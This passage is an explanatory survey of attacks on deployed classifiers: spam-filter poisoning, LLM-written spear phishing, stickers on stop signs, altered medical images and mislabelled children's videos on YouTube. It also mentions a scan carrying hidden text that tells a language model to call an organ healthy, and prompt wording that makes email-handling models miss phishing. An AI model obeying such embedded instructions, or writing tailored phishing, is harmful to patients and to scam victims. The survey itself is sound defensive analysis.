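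In the experiment, the spammer kept using the same word lists after the filter was retrained. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that filter owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, neither gained a lasting advantage. The filter stopped treating the spammer's favourite words as signs of genuine mail, so the spammer dropped them, and they then became useful again. Retraining also requires newly labelled mail, which is expensive to collect. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* therefore proposes a group of classifiers that can detect when its performance may be declining and retrain itself without human help.

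Retraining can also harm honest senders. If 240 of the next 1,000 spam messages contain "Thursday", the word will double the odds of spam instead of dividing them by six. Spammers will no longer benefit from padding messages with it, but every genuine message that mentions Thursday will also get spam odds 12 times higher than before.

An attacker can poison a filter's training data by sending spam full of ordinary words. The attack works even if the filter catches the spam, because training on correctly labelled spam teaches the filter to associate those words with spam. The attacker may want the filter to flag so much genuine mail that people switch it off. The attacker may also want to block certain messages, such as a competitor's offers, by filling spam with words they are likely to contain. People who can label mail for the filter can poison the data more directly by giving messages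 the wrong label.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) reviews experiments with such attacks. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one comparison and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. At 67 per cent, a third of the spam folder is genuine mail. One proposed defence is to ignore common words, and another is to give little or no weight to any word that an attacker could guess the recipient uses. Both also discard useful evidence. A word like "Thursday" is easy to guess because so many people write it, which is also why it helps to identify genuine mail. The words that remain, such as the names of colleagues and projects, are more useful to a personal filter than to one shared by millions.

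### Attackers without a budget

Research on robust image classifiers usually gives the attacker a randomly chosen picture and a small budget for changing it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in more than fifty papers on defences and argued that they seldom match a real threat to security. They distinguish attackers by what they have to preserve:

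- **Indistinguishable change:** nobody can tell the altered input from the original. The group found no convincing real case in which an attacker needed this.
- **Same content:** the input may look altered but must still show the same thing. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will put up with it.
- **Nothing suspicious:** the attacker can use any input that seems normal to the people present, such as a disguise that does not alarm a security guard.
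- **A required payload:** the attacker can use any input that does its job. An advertisement must still advertise, and a malicious program must still run.
- **No constraint:** the attacker can use anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

Spam is a required-payload attack, meaning the message can take any form that still serves the spammer's purpose. A spammer does not need to start from an existing message, so there may be no original from which to measure a distance. Even if a filter has a wide margin around every known spam message, a spammer can write a new one outside those margins. The filter needs to recognise the purpose of a message, however the sender words it.

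A spam filter is easier to defend when spammers settle on a method first, because the filter's owner can collect examples and train the filter on them. Most research on robust image classifiers tests the harder case, in which the attacker designs the attack after studying the finished classifier. Gilmer and colleagues criticise papers that do not specify which case they address, since a defence that works in one may be useless in the other.

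They acknowledge that a less noticeable change can help an attacker avoid discovery for longer or deny the attack more easily. They also exempt research with aims other than security, as well as some earlier work on spam and malware. Supporters of small budgets can reply that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make larger ones. This is true, but it does not show that resisting tiny changes makes a filter safer. If spammers have an easier way past the filter, it may miss just as much spam as before, and its owner may have given up accuracy on ordinary mail without any benefit.

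### How real attackers get past filters

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence that criminals use the mathematical attacks researchers study. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They also examined a security company's detector of phishing websites, which could not confidently classify 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The 100 pages with cropped, masked or blurred images that NIST describes come from this case study, and their creators used decades-old tricks.

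Attackers can use skill in place of computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings were hidden, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues found that none of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 had measured human effort.

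A deployed filter also uses more than one classifier. Facebook's spam system has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks that rely on many attempts. Few items reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker may not learn which change made the difference. This would make evasion much harder for Lowd and Meek's spammer, who needs thousands of clear answers from the filter.

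However, the phishing pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain, while a careful attacker tries to get well past the boundary, where the detector is confidently wrong. The sample might therefore have missed successful computed attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients.

Later researchers have drawn different conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that looks for intruders in network traffic, argues that outsiders can neither see the gradients nor freely query such systems, so most defences against gradient attacks would take a lot of resources and achieve little. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could try random changes and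 keep the best, without computing any gradient. These positions are closer than they look, because in a filter that only adds up word weights, the gradient is the list of weights, and a spammer who uses test messages to learn which words help is estimating it. Gradient attacks can reveal weaknesses that criminals might find by other means, but they are a poor guide to which weaknesses criminals will use first.

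An attacker who gets past the filter must still deceive the recipient. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Some pages fooled most of the participants, but others were easy to recognise. A crude alteration may get a page past the detector but alert users that it is fake.

### Language models on both sides

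Language models can disguise a spam message without making it look odd by rewording all of it in ordinary business prose. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) cites an experiment by Afane and colleagues in which such rewording substantially reduced the accuracy of traditional phishing detectors, including Gmail's spam filter. Columbia Engineering reports that senders now use AI in over half of spam emails. Hao, lead author of the study behind that figure, says attackers mainly use it to correct spelling and grammar, not to change their strategy.

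Personal messages are a bigger change, because they used to take time to write. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent harmless phishing emails to about 7,700 university staff as part of a security training programme. For some recipients, a program searched the web for the person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a message tailored to them. About 10 per cent of these recipients clicked the link (330 of 3,177), compared with about 4 per cent for generic messages, whether a person or a language model had written them. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each personal message, about 24 per cent clicked (24 of 99), but the automated messages took only about 45 seconds and cost about 3 US cents each.

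The staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced the number of clicks, and the program used fairly small models that can run on an attacker's own computer. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 101 participants in which 54 per cent clicked on fully automated messages and 54 per cent on messages by human experts, compared with 12 per cent in the control group. These figures are rough because each group had only about 25 people, but it would be unwise to count on human writers keeping their advantage.

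When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on their attacks, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) gives a 99.9 per cent detection rate for Google, but that figure covers spam in general, most of which is sent in bulk, whereas each message in the experiment was new. The links in the experiment also led to a training page, which may explain part of the gap, because a filter that inspects linked websites would have found nothing harmful. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda that personalised attacks make up only 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but are linked to 66 per cent of data breaches. If so, a filter could stop 99.9 per cent of phishing emails and still miss every personalised attack.

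Defenders can use language models too. *Constructing and Benchmarking* reports that general-purpose models detect phishing and spam at least as well as smaller models trained for the task. Running a large model on every email is expensive, and Cisco describes a design that runs one only when other detectors have medium confidence that a message is malicious. However, the large model then never checks messages that the other detectors confidently classify as safe.

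A language model's verdict also depends on its instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested models that handle email on their own and found that some missed more than 97 per cent of phishing messages under instructions chosen to make them fail. An organisation can therefore make a capable filter fail with a few badly chosen sentences. People fall for about 9 to 20 per cent of phishing messages in controlled simulations, but that is ordinary human performance compared with the models' worst case, so the figures do not show that people are better at spotting phishing.

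### What each error costs

An advertisement that gets past a spam filter wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time, but a phishing message can cost a person their savings or give a criminal access to an employer's network. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites a count of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. The highest median losses come from business email compromise, in which the sender typically poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Such a request may contain no suspicious links or typical spam words.

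Dalvi and colleagues penalized every missed spam message by 1 point because they considered a single one relatively insignificant. That is reasonable for advertisements but not for phishing. If both count equally, a filter may improve its score by catching a thousand more advertisements while missing one more fraudulent invoice, even though most people would rather delete the advertisements themselves than receive the invoice.

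The same group called the loss of a genuine message "potentially disastrous", and such losses are also the hardest to notice. Someone who never sees a job offer has no reason to look for it, and the employer may take the silence as a refusal. Users do see spam that reaches the inbox and can report it, so a filter's owner hears more about missed spam than about lost mail. Retraining on these reports can make the filter stricter than its users want. Users could correct this by checking the spam folder regularly, but that takes up some of the time the filter is supposed to save.

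Measures outside the filter can prevent some of the harm. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login and limiting what each account can access, so that one click does not compromise a whole organisation. The service could also notify senders when it blocks their messages, so that honest senders could telephone or try again. But spammers would receive the same notices and could use them to find out which words get through, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does.

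## Road signs and medical images

A spammer controls exactly what text the filter receives. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign has less control over what the classifier receives, because a car's camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles. Medical images are more like email, since a clinic usually submits a finished file. The person who submits it may also profit from a misclassification.

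### What an attack has to survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the main obstacles to fooling a classifier with an altered road sign. The sign's size and angle in the picture change as a car approaches, and light and weather vary. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a change of one or two brightness steps may be too faint for a camera to record. A car also films the sign in many frames and can classify it by majority vote, so fooling it in one frame achieves little.

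In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found that the physical attacks of the time did not disrupt object detection from a moving vehicle. They thought this was because each altered picture worked only within a small range of distances. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make one that worked under most viewing conditions.

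The same year, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Their program simulates many views of an object, with random distances, rotations, lighting and camera noise, and looks for the alteration that works best on average:

max over x′ of E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here t is a random view, P is the classifier's score for the category the attacker wants, and d measures how different the altered object x′ looks from the original x in that view. The constant λ sets how much the search penalises visible differences.

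Averaging over several distances changes which alteration the search selects. Suppose the score must shift by 2 points to cross the decision boundary. Pattern A shifts it by 10 points from one distance but by nothing from four others, while pattern B shifts it by 3 points from all five. An attack optimized on a single picture from A's best distance would select A, which fails from the other four. Averaging selects B, which crosses the boundary from all five, because B's average shift is 3 points and A's is 2.

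The group 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. Making an attack work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change.

### The stop-sign experiments

Eykholt and colleagues applied a similar method to full-size road signs, using real photographs as well as simulated variations. They trained one classifier on 17 common American signs and another on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones. The first was 91 per cent accurate on unaltered test pictures and the second was 95.7 per cent accurate. As attackers, the researchers had full access to both classifiers. They either covered a stop sign with a poster that had a faint pattern or added black and white stickers that resembled graffiti or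 abstract art.

The group photographed the signs from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some of the signs from a car as it approached from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier reported the speed limit the attackers had chosen.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames from the moving car |
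|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with a faint pattern | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Abstract-art stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These results show that an attack can survive changes of distance and angle, but the researchers tested classifiers alone, not cars. They used phone video and cropped each picture by hand to show the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign itself. When they cropped more randomly, the abstract-art stickers produced the chosen speed limit 70 per cent of the time on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the German one. Counting all wrong answers, the error rates were 90 and 100 per cent respectively.

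### Why production cars did better

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported a successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how general such results were on four popular car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used them to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the cars. They designed each attack on two publicly available machine-learning models and drove past each altered sign three times.

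The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, and one of them used the method of Eykholt and colleagues.

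Wang and colleagues' attacks had to transfer to systems whose workings they did not know, while Eykholt and colleagues had full access to theirs. The goals also differed, because making a sign disappear is not the same as making a classifier mistake it for another sign. Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. When they showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been, those three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

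If a car memorises the signs it sees, hiding a sign from it becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose the car has m chances to memorise a sign, and an attack works each time with probability x. Hiding a sign requires the attack to work every time, which has probability xᵐ, while faking one requires it to work at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3 per cent of the time and faking 97 per cent. These formulas assume the chances are independent, but an attack that fails at one moment will often fail at the next, so the real gap may be smaller.

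Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled did have memory. The test also made hiding the sign harder than it would be in traffic, because the team drove at 5 miles per hour for safety. Covering 50 metres took about 22 seconds at that speed. At 30 miles per hour it would take less than 4, which gives a car fewer chances to memorise the sign.

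### False signs and invisible light

Later work supports the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertisements or street art but that cars recognise as signs. Two production cars displayed a false speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour or a false "children crossing" warning on 97 per cent of passes. The researchers only watched the display, so this test does not show that either car would have braked. In a simulator, a car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten trials. Earlier attacks never stopped it because they worked only at short range.

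Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21 per cent thought the pictures contained a real sign of the relevant kind, compared with 90 per cent for genuine signs. But only 41 per cent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find one odd without suspecting that it could affect a car.

Defences against these pictures can do more harm than the attack. One program that looks for suspicious regions reduced the attack's success rate to 44 per cent, but the system then detected only 4 per cent of genuine signs. Another kept 97 per cent of genuine detections but left the attack's success rate at 83 per cent.

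*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with no visible clue. A rotating display mounted on a sign gives off infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record. The paper reports high success rates against 12 image classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres. The attack needs dim light and a camera without an infrared filter. A filter is therefore an obvious defence, but some cars use infrared cameras for better night vision.

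### Tests on medical images

Medical images are easier to attack in one way. Hospitals take them from standard positions with standard exposure, so an altered file doesn't have to work from changing views. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained three classifiers, one each for collapsed lungs, melanoma (a skin cancer) and eye disease caused by diabetes. They then tried two attacks. One used the projected-gradient method to change the whole image invisibly, and the other added a visible patch that works on any image. The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier still got right.

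| Images | Retina photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Invisible change, full access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invisible change, made on a substitute | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Computed patch, full access | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Computed patch, made on a substitute | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch from a real image of the wrong category | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

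The last row shows that covering part of the image accounts for only a small part of the damage. The substitutes had the same design as the targets, which makes transfer easier. The group considers this realistic because most successful medical classifiers are adapted from a few public networks. The classifiers had no defences, so the results don't show how well a protected system would do.

Specialists often disagree about medical images, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that human reviewers would find it almost impossible to detect changes to borderline ones. Someone who alters such an image still commits fraud, but proving it requires evidence about the file rather than the diagnosis. The group suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it. This would expose later changes, but not a patch on the lens.

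### Who would want a wrong diagnosis

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue that the most likely attackers already work in the health system. American doctors and hospitals earn more when insurers approve their claims, and insurers save money by rejecting them. Insurers use machine learning to check the billing codes that describe each diagnosis and treatment. Some providers already upcode, billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed.

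If an insurer required a classifier to confirm melanoma before paying for surgery, a dishonest dermatologist could alter a photograph of a harmless mole so that the classifier labeled it melanoma. Sending a photograph of another patient's melanoma would be simpler, but the insurer could check whose skin it showed. An invisible alteration would pass that check. Insurers could cheat too, for example by altering images of mild eye disease to avoid paying for treatment.

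Some ways of influencing the classifier are not clearly dishonest. Finlayson and colleagues cite advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers are likely to refuse the claim. The advice is to bill instead for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the claim is still true, and if the patient is entitled to the treatment, the change of codes prevents a wrongful refusal. A doctor who photographs a mole from whichever angle gives the desired answer is harder to judge, since any angle is permissible but the choice may mislead.

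The 2019 article says that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Finlayson adds in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that he knew of no insurer or regulator using image classifiers for approvals, and he calls attacks on such systems hypothetical. He also thinks people are unlikely to use adversarial attacks to hurt patients, noting that few had seemed motivated to hack pacemakers although methods had existed for more than a decade.

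No well-documented case has emerged since, although an invisible change could easily go unreported. In a test described in Health Imaging's *Staged cyberattack altering mammography images deceives both AI and radiologists*, a classifier misread 69.1 per cent of manipulated breast scans, and five radiologists told real images from fakes with 29 to 71 per cent accuracy. Behrends reports that speakers at a 2026 radiology congress showed a scan with hidden text instructing a language model to call the organ healthy, but does not establish that anyone used it in an attack. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an attack on X-ray software at an NHS trust in 2026, but the account is uncorroborated and it is not known who writes the site.

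### Comparing the harms

The same kind of technical failure can have very different consequences. The table compares what could happen, not how often it does.

| Error | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Might a person notice in time? | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phishing email reaches the inbox | Can cost someone their savings | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Yes, before clicking or paying | Usually the attacker's target |
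| A car misses a stop sign | Can kill | Not after a collision | An attentive driver might, within seconds | Often bystanders |
| A car obeys a false sign | Sudden braking can cause a crash | Not after a collision | The driver might, but drivers behind have less warning | Often bystanders |
| A classifier approves needless surgery | Pain, scarring and medical risk | The insurer can recover the money, but the surgery is permanent | A second doctor might, over days or weeks | The insurer is the target, the patient a bystander |
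| A classifier misses a disease | Can delay vital treatment | Sometimes, if another test finds it early enough | A doctor who checks the image might | The patient, even if the attacker only wants to save money |

Having more time to catch an error matters less if nobody is well placed to catch it. A driver has only seconds but can see the stop sign and wants to avoid a crash. In the surgery case, the patient may have weeks, but the doctor they trust to spot the mistake is the attacker. A second opinion helps only if it comes from someone who doesn't profit from the operation and who examines the patient instead of relying on the altered image.

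Drivers are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. The systems that Wang and colleagues tested display signs to a human driver, but a driverless taxi may have nobody at the wheel. Pedestrians and people in other cars cannot see what a car's display shows, and they never chose to rely on its classifier. An altered sign can affect any passing car with a vulnerable system, so the attacker may not know who will be hurt. An attacker can switch on the infrared display for a particular car, but a crash could still injure others.

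## Harmful videos that reach young children

Some uploaders have disguised violent or sexual videos as ordinary cartoons. Other unsuitable videos reach small children by accident, because somebody made them for teenagers or people disagree about what a small child should see. A driver can often see a stop sign that the car's classifier has missed, but a three-year-old watching cartoons can't tell that a platform has mislabelled a video, and the adult who could may be in another room.

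### From upload to a child's screen

Suppose someone uploads a fake episode of *Peppa Pig*, a cartoon for pre-school children, in which a dentist tortures Peppa. The uploader chooses the video's title, search tags and thumbnail, all of which can be misleading.

The uploader can also declare whether the video is for children, using the "made for kids" label that YouTube introduced in November 2019 to comply with COPPA, an American law on children's online privacy. According to *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues, 2022), a channel can apply the label to all its videos, to none of them, or to each one separately, and the label switches off comments, notifications and personalised advertising. The uploader may lose viewers and money as a result, so someone who makes videos for toddlers has a reason to leave it off. YouTube runs a machine-learning system to correct wrong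 labels, but it can also make mistakes. Even an accurate label doesn't mean that a video is safe. The fake episode is aimed at small children, so "made for kids" is accurate, but no small child should watch it.

As of 2022, YouTube used machine learning to look for content that broke its rules. A harmful video that this check misses stays available, and the recommendation system can suggest it to viewers. According to research summarised in Papadamou's *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), that system uses signs of engagement and satisfaction, such as likes. A fake episode that small children watch eagerly may therefore appear next to the real programme. Recommendations can also go wrong when every video is labelled correctly, for instance if a child who has been watching *Peppa Pig* is offered a horror parody meant for teenagers.

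Viewers and "trusted flaggers", who include individuals, government agencies and charities, can report a video for YouTube employees to review. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva et al., 2019) suggests that YouTube relied heavily on such reports and that manual review could not keep up with the number of uploads. Reports work especially badly for this audience, because a two-year-old can't file one and a parent in the next room doesn't know there is anything to report. Reviewers can also misjudge a video or disagree about it. If they find a violation, the channel usually gets a warning first and strikes for later violations. A third strike within 90 days closes the channel, a heavy penalty if the reviewers were wrong.

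YouTube Kids, a separate app with parental controls, has a narrower selection of videos, but disturbing ones have appeared there too. *Did your child get disturbed by an inappropriate advertisement on YouTube?* (Liu, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which children still watched the main site more than the app.

### Elsagate

The best-known failure of this process is Elsagate, named after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. From about 2016, uploaders put Elsa, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and other popular characters into videos with violence and sexual innuendo. The thumbnails usually looked innocent, which helped deceive parents and children. Many of the videos had hundreds of thousands of views and more likes than dislikes.

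In 2017 journalists and members of a Reddit forum drew attention to the videos, and YouTube deleted accounts and tightened its rules. Among the channels that Gkolemi and colleagues studied, the number created each year peaked in 2016 and then fell steeply. They credit YouTube's measures, but channels with only suitable videos followed the same pattern, so the fall may have another cause. Some of the old videos survived. In May 2022 the group could still watch one, with 7.6 million views, in which a vampire bites Elsa.

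### Deciding what is disturbing

Papadamou and colleagues ran the first large study of such videos. They searched YouTube for phrases from the Reddit forum on Elsagate and from another forum that lists full-length cartoons, and they added random and popular videos. They then followed YouTube's recommendations from these 12,097 videos for up to three steps, which added about 845,000 more. Two of the researchers and one of 76 students each chose one of four labels for each of about 5,000 videos.

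| Label | Meaning | Videos | No longer online in May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Aimed at children aged 1 to 5 and fit for them | 1,513 | 9.65% |
| Disturbing | Aimed at the same children but unfit for them | 929 | 20.5% |
| Restricted | Aimed at older viewers and unfit for anyone under 17 | 419 | 2.5% |
| Irrelevant | Aimed at older viewers and otherwise acceptable | 1,936 | 2.4% |

The annotators often disagreed. The group measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

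κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The annotators' kappa was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means that people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means that they always agree. Two annotators choosing labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would have agreed about 31 per cent of the time, so a kappa of 0.60 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 72 per cent of the videos. The two researchers, who had more practice, had a kappa of 0.69.

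The group treated a label as correct if at least two of the three annotators chose it. It dropped the 4 per cent of videos on which all three disagreed, leaving 4,797. The study's accuracy figures therefore exclude the hardest cases, about 200 videos, but a classifier in use on YouTube would have to label such videos too.

The definition leaves plenty of room for disagreement. A video aimed at toddlers counts as disturbing if it deserves an American film rating of PG ("parental guidance suggested") or stricter. *Frozen* is rated PG, so it would count as disturbing if the annotators thought it was aimed at children under six. The same label covers graphic nudity and child abuse. Yet the group accepted pictures of Tom hitting Jerry as mild cartoon violence. The parents of a nervous four-year-old might reasonably be stricter, while other parents might be more relaxed.

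### A classifier that never watched the videos

The group trained a neural network on the labelled videos, using each one's title, tags, thumbnail, numbers of views, likes, dislikes and comments, and details such as its length and the number of rude words in its title. The network did not use the footage itself. Papadamou explains in his thesis that adding 45 frames from each video lowered the accuracy and made training take more than 50 times as much computation. With fewer than 5,000 examples, the network may have had too little to learn from.

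The network chose correctly among four labels for 64.0 per cent of the videos. Answering "irrelevant" every time would have been right for 40.4 per cent. Using the thumbnail alone gave 63.6 per cent accuracy, so the other inputs added almost nothing. Relying on the thumbnail is a weakness because an uploader can put any thumbnail on any video.

Titles and tags were poor guides as well. The group had collected the Elsagate search videos because they were likely to be disturbing. Among those it labelled, 78.6 per cent of the videos with "Peppa" in the title were disturbing, as were 82.6 per cent of those with "Spiderman". A filter that treated these names as warning signs across YouTube would also flag the real *Peppa Pig*. Disturbing and suitable videos shared many of the same tags, and their thumbnails showed similar characters. A few dozen disturbing videos were in YouTube's education and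 music categories, and most of these were nursery rhymes, *Peppa Pig* videos and the like.

The group merged the four labels into two to get a more accurate classifier. Suitable and irrelevant videos became "appropriate", and disturbing and restricted ones became "inappropriate". Accuracy rose to 84.3 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for labelling every video "appropriate".

### Checking how common the videos are

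The two-way classifier flagged 2,447 of the 233,337 videos that the group had collected from the Elsagate searches and the recommendations that followed. The group reported this figure, 1.05 per cent, as the share of inappropriate videos. Among videos from other child-related searches, the share was 0.45 per cent. But if inappropriate videos are this rare, false positives can easily outnumber correct flags.

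The paper doesn't give the false-positive rate. It can be inferred if the published scores are simple averages over the two classes. Average recall, the share of each class that the classifier recognised, was 89.0 per cent. Let i be the recall for inappropriate videos and a the recall for appropriate ones. Inappropriate videos made up 28.1 per cent of the labelled set, so

(i + a) / 2 = 0.890 and 0.281i + 0.719a = 0.843.

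The solution is i = 0.997 and a = 0.783, which corresponds to these numbers of videos:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Inappropriate (1,348)** | 1,344 | 4 |
| **Appropriate (3,449)** | 750 | 2,699 |

On this reading, the classifier wrongly flagged about 22 per cent of appropriate videos. The inference is well supported because the same table reproduces the paper's other scores almost exactly. It gives an average precision of 82.0 per cent and an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.9 per cent, compared with the 82.1 and 82.9 that the paper reports. If the paper's scores described the inappropriate class alone, accuracy would have been about 91 per cent, not 84.3.

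With a false-positive rate of 22 per cent, the classifier would have flagged about 51,000 of the 233,337 collected videos even if every one had been harmless. It flagged 2,447. The standard correction for a classifier's errors runs into the same problem:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall for inappropriate videos − false-positive rate).

Correcting the flagged share of 1.05 per cent for a false-positive rate of 22 per cent gives a true share below zero, which is impossible. The classifier must therefore have behaved very differently on the collected videos than on the labelled ones, so its accuracy on the labelled videos is not evidence for the 1.05 per cent figure.

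Neither the paper nor Papadamou's thesis explains the difference. The group may have used a higher threshold for the large collection. Most of the recommended videos may also have been much easier to classify than the labelled ones, many of which came from searches designed to find disturbing material. Annotators had already judged 1,181 of the Elsagate-related videos inappropriate. If the classifier recognised nearly all of these, they account for almost half of its flags, and it flagged only about 1,300 of the other 231,000 videos.

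### Ten clicks from a cartoon

The group also simulated a child who clicks at random. A program searched YouTube for a phrase, opened one of the top ten results and then chose from the recommended videos for up to ten steps. It made 100 of these walks for each phrase. The program reached at least one flagged video in 3.5 per cent of walks that started with phrases from the Elsagate searches, with the inappropriate words removed, and in 1.3 per cent of walks that started with other children's phrases. Most of the flagged videos appeared near the start of a walk.

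The paper's abstract says young children are "likely" to encounter disturbing videos. That is a strong word for a 3.5 per cent chance in a single session, but the chance grows with repeated sessions. A child who had one such session every day for 30 days would encounter at least one flagged video with probability 1 − 0.965³⁰, or about 66 per cent. At the lower rate, the probability would be about 32 per cent. Both figures assume that the days are independent. The true chance could be higher or lower, because real children don't click at random and the program received recommendations that were not personalised.

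The researchers checked by hand the 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the walks and found that 286 of them, or 84.6 per cent, were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that it had passed as appropriate, and 1.6 per cent of these were disturbing. At that rate, about 2,800 of the videos that passed would be disturbing, roughly ten times as many as the classifier caught, though the researchers present the error as small.

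The sample of 300 contained only about five disturbing videos, so the number missed could plausibly be from 1,000 to 7,000. Even 1,000 would be more than three times the number caught, so the figure of 3.5 per cent is probably too low, at least by the group's own broad definition of disturbing. The same classifier had apparently missed only about 4 of the 1,348 inappropriate videos in the labelled set.

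### How long the videos stayed up

By May 2019, 20.5 per cent of the disturbing videos were no longer online, compared with 9.65 per cent of the suitable ones. These figures include videos that their uploaders had deleted, so they don't show how many YouTube removed. Only 6.9 per cent of the remaining disturbing videos had an age restriction. Uploaders had posted the disturbing videos an average of 942 days earlier, which gave YouTube plenty of time to find them.

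Gkolemi and colleagues checked the same videos again in mid-2021 and found 58.8 per cent of the disturbing ones still available. Of the 789 channels that had uploaded at least one of them, 559 (71 per cent) were still open, although the paper's abstract gives 44 per cent. YouTube most often gave spam or deceptive practices as the reason for closing a channel, so a closure does not show that YouTube had recognised a danger to children.

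The counts of surviving videos are hard to reconcile. Gkolemi and colleagues found 1,505 of the 1,513 suitable videos still online in 2021, although nearly a tenth had been missing two years earlier. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that 30 per cent were gone. Unless many uploaders hid their videos and later restored them, at least one of these counts is wrong. Some disturbing videos may have stayed up because they broke no rule. A cartoon that deserves a PG rating may be wrong for a toddler, but that doesn't mean YouTube ought to delete it.

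Gkolemi and colleagues also tried to identify the channels from their descriptions, keywords and similar details. Their best classifier using only what YouTube would know when a channel opens gave a randomly chosen disturbing channel a higher score than a randomly chosen suitable one about 87 per cent of the time. But 42 per cent of the channels in this test were disturbing. Suppose only 1 per cent of new channels are, and a filter catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 20 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 new channels, it would flag 80 disturbing ones and 1,980 others. The researchers propose using the scores to help moderators find suspicious accounts, which is safer than closing channels automatically.

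### Imitation and intent

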